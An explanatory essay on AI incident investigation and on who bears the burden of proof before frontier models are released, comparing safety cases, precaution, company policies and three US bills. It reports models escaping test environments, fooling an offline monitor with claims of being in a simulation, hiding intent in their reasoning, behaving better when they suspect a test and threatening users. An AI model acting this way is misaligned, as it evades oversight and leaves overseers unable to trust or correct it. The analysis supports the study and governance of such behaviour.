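Soon after its incident, AISI could not yet tell when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI as saying that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new; that alone warrants attention". An overseer deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know how likely the conduct is to happen again and how much harm it would do. A maintainer who accepts malicious code suffers the same loss even if the attacker thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise.

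The cause still matters because it helps predict where the behaviour will recur. Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to attack anything. But if careless pursuit of the task was the main cause, similar behaviour should appear outside hacking exercises, and to some extent it did. On ordinary programming tasks that investigators had built to have no permitted solution, Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundary of its test environment in about 60% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in none. The 60% doesn't estimate how often this happens in real work, but it is a good reason to restrict what Mythos 5 can access.

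Blame requires more evidence, and it falls on people and companies. A court deciding whether a provider was at fault would ask what its staff knew and what precautions they took, and most of that evidence is in the company's training and testing records. Anthropic, for example, trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for stopping when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The company released the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable and the alignment tests of the time showed only a small difference. It now believes that removing the exercises was a mistake. Someone could assess whether that choice was careless without determining what the model believed.

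A rule that made a provider's liability depend on its model's intent would reward providers whose models nobody can interpret. Winter (2026) warns in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. Such a rule would make that problem worse.

### When a search for bad intent finds nothing

Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to hide their actions from the people running the tests, or that they had goals beyond the task. As with the search of the phone carriers' files, this is reassuring only to the extent that the search would have found such signs if they existed. If it would expose only one hidden aim in ten, finding nothing lowers a 10% probability of a hidden aim to 9.1%. A model that treats everything it does as part of an approved exercise also has little reason to hide anything, so it may be less open in situations where it has more to hide.

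A model's written reasoning is the easiest place to search, but it can mislead. Anthropic's offline monitor, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. When the investigators removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. The model's claims about a simulation had persuaded the monitor that nothing was wrong. Similarly, the judges of the pricing agents saw nothing collusive in reasoning that accompanied collusive prices.

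Training can also make reasoning less informative. Summerfield and colleagues cite *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues, 2025). When researchers monitored models' reasoning during training to stop them cheating, the models seem to have learned not to reveal their intentions in that reasoning. A clean record from a model trained this way is therefore weaker evidence than the same record from a model that had no reason to leave things out. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests of unreleased models, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

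Good behaviour in a test is also less informative if the model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reruns because it recognised the simulation too often. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 attacked less partly because its reasoning more often mentioned a possible alignment test. An evaluator could count only the runs in which the model mentioned no such suspicion, but if it did so in nine runs out of ten, getting 100 usable runs would take about 1,000, and those 100 might be unusual in other ways.

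Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a suspected test as important evidence, even though the model may have acted that way only because it thought nothing was at stake. They point out that models sometimes state that they are in a simulation when they are doing real work. Suppose a model does serious harm in 30% of the jobs it believes are simulations, and mistakes one real job in 1,000 for a simulation. In a million real jobs, it will make that mistake about 1,000 times and do serious harm in about 300 of those cases.

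## Releasing a frontier model: proving safety or proving danger

Someone has to decide whether a company can release a new frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, before most of the relevant evidence exists. An incident investigation, by contrast, starts from something a model has already done. The default could be to allow the release unless somebody shows that the model is dangerous, or to block it until the company shows that the model is safe. Both defaults lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but it seldom is for frontier models.

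American drug law shows how much the default can matter. In 1960, a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. The law required safety tests, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, didn't know that thalidomide caused birth defects. She kept objecting because the company's safety data were poor, and the drug was still waiting for approval when doctors abroad discovered the danger in late 1961. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States. If Kelsey had needed proof of danger, she would have had to let the drug through. In 1962, Congress ended automatic approval, so a new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it.

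### How a safety case works

A company that has to show its model is safe needs a safety case. British regulators have required these from operators of North Sea oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to work out for itself what could go wrong and explain why its precautions are sufficient.

For an AI agent that writes and runs code, the case might begin with the claim that releasing it adds less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe over the next year. The company then lists the ways a catastrophe could happen. Someone might use the agent to help build a biological weapon or plan a cyberattack, a thief might copy the model, or the agent might do something destructive that nobody asked for. For each, the company gives an argument, the evidence for it and the conditions that would invalidate it.

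In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe four kinds of argument a company can make that its AI is safe. The company may show that the agent can't do the harm even when experts push it to try (inability). If it can, monitoring and limited permissions may be enough to stop it (control). The company may also show that the agent reliably behaves well even when it could do harm (trustworthiness). For systems too advanced for people to evaluate, the company might rely on the judgment of other AI systems with a good record (deference). Inability is the easiest to support because an evaluator can watch the model fail, but the argument may not apply to the next model.

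A safety case can miss a fatal hazard. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the case as paperwork.

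Small doubts also add up. If a case depends on ten claims and the company is 99% sure of each, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is false, assuming the errors are unrelated. Safeguards can also share weaknesses. Two filters that each miss one attack in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their failures were unrelated. But if half the attacks that get past the first filter also get past the second, together they miss one in 200.

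The company's reasoning may also be wrong, a problem that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) examine in *Probing the Improbable*. If there is a 1% chance that the company's argument is badly flawed, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, ten times the risk the company set out to rule out.

Some researchers want the law to require developers to make such a case, an approach called affirmative safety. *Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk systems be required to show that their activities keep risk below a limit set by a regulator. They would provide evidence about the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency. Even excellent test results would not be enough if an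 intruder could easily steal the model.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends leaving a margin of safety below the intolerable level, because estimates of both the risk and the safeguards are uncertain. It also recommends affirmative safety to encourage companies to comply.

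### Acting because nobody can rule the danger out

AI companies already take on the burden of proof in some situations. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that it had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this. It applied the safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out the possibility, as it had for every earlier model.

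One test shows why the result was hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. The ratio is about 2.5, and Anthropic had estimated that the risk would be acceptable up to 2.8. But each average had a margin of error of 13 points, so the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8. Because the test left this uncertain, a rule that required proof of danger would have left the safeguards off.

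OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it turned on the safeguards for that level of capability. Google DeepMind's framework uses early-warning tests with alert levels set below the dangerous capability, so the company can prepare before a model reaches it.

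These triggers make sense because they usually lead to extra safeguards rather than a ban. If a trigger is mistaken, some harmless questions go unanswered and the company spends more on security, so the evidence threshold can be low. But the company decides for itself whether it has ruled out the danger, and it can rewrite the rule. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, relies more on published risk reports and drops an earlier promise to stop on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic reasoned that stopping alone might leave the lead to less careful developers. That is a serious argument, but it also means that the reversed burden lasts only as long as the company thinks competition allows it.

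### A probable conclusion with an inadequate proof

Anthropic claimed in one of these risk reports that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning model behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend, was low as of July 2026. METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that October. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But it found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version of the report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

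METR could consistently accept the claim while rejecting the proof offered for it. A reviewer might be 95% sure that a model is safe enough before opening the company's report, because the model still fails at most of what a catastrophe would require. If every safe model would produce the evidence in the report, but so would 80% of unsafe ones, reading it would raise that probability only to 96%.

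The company can release this model under a rule that requires proof of danger, but not under one that requires the company to be 99% sure the model is safe, even though it probably is. The reviewer's confidence also won't carry over to a more capable model. If the next model can do most of what a catastrophe would require, the reviewer might start out 50% confident that it's safe, and an equally weak report would raise that only to 56%.

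A regulator has to specify whether it is judging the model itself or the company's proof that the model is safe. If it judges the model, it can use everything it knows, and the company doesn't have to prove the obvious. Requiring good proof, however, gives the company a reason to develop better ways of showing safety while models are still too weak to do much harm. If regulators accept poor reports for weak models, they may have nothing better to rely on when stronger models arrive.

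### Why developers might have to prove safety

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and they don't have to share what they know. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. They also quote a legal guide's warning to companies that if engineers report possible design faults by email, an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. When others have to prove danger, a company has a reason not to put its concerns in writing.

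A good record is also poor evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger, one of the paper's examples, completed nine missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Nine successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%. An overseer who waits for an irreversible catastrophe as proof of danger will get that proof too late to prevent the harm.

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from gathering it. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to delay the ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner.

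They list 15 process rules for AI, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine as of February 2025, while the United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted only one, a government AI institute. Several US states have since passed laws on frontier safety.

Casper and colleagues make a very strong case for requiring developers to test their models and report the results, because the worst likely outcome is unnecessary paperwork. But their argument doesn't establish that a developer with inconclusive results should be barred from selling its model. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, and a rule that keeps a model off the market until its developer proves it safe is substantive.

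Critics compare today's calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. A prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. This is a good reason to check the article's claims, but it doesn't refute them. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect. When a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act without "reasonably positive evidence", there was already strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. The evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe is much weaker, so asking for more is more reasonable.

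### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has dealt with the same problem for decades. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing ..." when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle doesn't, however, require anyone to prove that an activity is safe.

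Under the UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature (1982), people who want to start an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature should demonstrate that its expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. If nobody fully understands the possible harm, the activity should not proceed. Applied literally to frontier models, this second rule would probably block the release of all of them, since nobody fully understands what they might do.

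International courts have been reluctant to infer a reversed burden of proof from the precautionary principle. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina argued that Uruguay had to prove that a paper mill would not harm the river they share. The International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant, but held that it did not reverse the burden. The principle is therefore good support for acting on incomplete evidence about AI, but placing the burden of proof on developers requires a separate argument.

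### Objections and answers

Critics of requiring developers to prove safety point out that nobody can fully prove a negative. Even showing with 95% confidence that a model fails dangerously in fewer than one in a million conversations takes about three million test conversations without such a failure, and the tests have to resemble real use. Supporters can answer that a safety case only has to show that the risk is below a limit. Monitoring, restricted access and evidence that the model can't cause the harm can all support that claim without millions of tests. This answers the logical objection, but developers still can't meet the requirement if the limit is stricter than any available method can establish.

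The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the most important requirements in a proposed federal framework for AI, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. A regulator that required them for approval now would have to ban every model or accept reports that prove little. But if nobody requires the evidence, companies have less reason to develop the methods. A sensible compromise would be to require the tests now and make approval depend on them only once they work, though dangerous models could be released in the meantime.

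Delaying a release can also harm people. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear plants, and electricity became more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated that the higher prices led people to use less heating in cold weather, which caused well over a thousand additional deaths, more than the accident itself. Withholding a model that could help doctors or find security flaws might do similar harm, and the people who would have benefited may never know it.

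Supporters of precaution can reply that a short delay loses only part of the benefit, whereas a catastrophe may be permanent. Whether that justifies a review depends on how reliably the review catches dangerous models. If a model would bring its users $1 billion a month, a three-month review costs $3 billion. If the model also has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model would cause $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. The review is then worthwhile only if it would catch more than 30% of dangerous models.

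Opponents also worry that a costly approval process would protect the largest companies from competition, since they can afford hundreds of safety staff. One answer is to exempt smaller developers. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in the House in July 2026 reserves its most expensive duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But such an exemption leaves the public protected only while dangerous models are expensive to build. Casper and colleagues defend cost and computing thresholds mainly for process rules, where including the wrong company does little harm. They accept that these thresholds can be poor proxies for risk.

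The hardest objection for supporters to answer concerns speculative harms. If someone claims that a catastrophe would be a million times as bad as a mistaken ban, the threshold formula justifies a ban when the catastrophe's probability is about one in a million, and almost nobody can show that a new technology's risk is lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose book *AI Snake Oil* Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI aren't meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate them. The venture capitalist Martin Casado wants to keep existing rules until people understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems.

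A supporter can limit the argument by requiring some evidence of a mechanism, such as a test in which a model performs a dangerous step. That would exclude many imaginary harms while leaving at least some serious ones. Someone who thinks that nobody can estimate the risk without past data also has no basis for calling it negligible.

In 2024, members of Congress who opposed a California safety bill argued that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. There is still little such evidence, but models have since broken into real companies' systems during tests, and the sponsors of one of the new federal bills cite these break-ins. The incidents support stricter controls on models that can act on the internet, but they are much weaker evidence about biological weapons.

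### What the US government does now

The US government already influences when companies release frontier models. Executive Order 14409, from 2026, set up a voluntary review before release. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch but started with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the Trump administration had cleared a broad release. The think tank considers this de facto government approval.

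The system has no clear burden or standard of proof. Five senators criticised the administration's "unpredictable oversight" and "opaque standards" in a letter announced in August 2026 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Among other questions, they asked which officials decide on a model's release and what legal authority they would use to restrict access (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). A company facing such a process can't know what evidence would be enough. Outsiders can't tell whether the government cleared GPT-5.6 because the evidence was good or because OpenAI wanted to start selling it.

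### Three bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, and none was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in where they place the burden of proof.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the rule for drugs. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing (Targeted News Service, 3 December). Under such a requirement, a developer is usually refused approval if its evidence is inadequate, and the model stays unreleased while the regulator decides. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting of this kind, either by licensed private bodies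 or by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that evaluates AI models.

The FRONTIER Act starts from the opposite default. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists Representative Lori Trahan among its sponsors. The July text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

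The government would have to justify any such restriction. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might rule out informal requests like the one to OpenAI if officials cited such a risk as their reason.

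Large developers would still have to publish a safety framework, pay for an annual audit and report serious incidents, even some that harmed nobody. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the government would receive a lot of information but could act only on large events. As with the town's pricing agents, it is reasonable to set a lower threshold for demanding information than for suspending a product, but the gap between the two is a weakness. If a model repeatedly escaped its developer's control without yet threatening a catastrophe, the developer would have to report it, but the emergency power might not apply. The Foundation for American Innovation instead considers it a strength that the department would intervene only when the risk is imminent.

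The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also defines risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, this allows up to a 1% chance of catastrophe. But if an existing model already provides $9 billion of those benefits, the new one adds only $1 billion, and counting only that addition would lower the limit to 0.1%. The definition doesn't specify whether to count total or added benefits, so two honest assessors could set limits that differ by a factor of ten.

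One provision does reverse the burden of proof, but it places that burden on the auditors. If models that a verification organisation has approved turn out not to meet this standard, the organisation loses its licence unless it shows that it identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, which the developer failed to make. This gives auditors a strong reason to report doubts, perhaps too many.

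Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards, though it keeps the power to block dangerous models. The July version would have prevented states from imposing their own new requirements in several areas, but the revised bill, like the other two, leaves stronger state laws in place.

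The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representative Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, argued that companies should "be able to show they've done their homework" before a model goes into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

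Resident evaluators could run the tests themselves, so it would matter less who formally bears the burden of production. The burden of persuasion would still matter when the tests were inconclusive, and a Secretary who is allowed to block a model isn't necessarily required to. Testing before internal use addresses a risk that a rule about public release would miss, since a model can do harm while only its developer is using it.

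The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A victim might not have to prove that the developer was careless, but someone would still have to trace the harm to the model. Liability lets a company release a model without first persuading anyone that it is safe, but makes the company pay if the model causes harm. This works well only when the company can afford to pay for the harm, and it might not be able to pay for a catastrophe.

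| | Default for a new model | Main burden | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | The company may release it, but the government may ask it to wait | Unclear | Voluntary review under an executive order |
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Developer has to qualify for approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Release allowed unless the government intervenes | Government has to justify an emergency order | Introduced in the House; since revised |
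| SAFE AI Act | Government tests before internal use or release | Developer has to meet standards; government decides whether to block | Discussion draft |

Companies are also trying to influence where the burden falls. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A company can therefore accept a heavy burden in its own policy, which, unlike a law, it can change, while proposing a lighter one for legislation.

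Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, during which companies may release several generations of models. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Meanwhile, Hashim and colleagues report, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.
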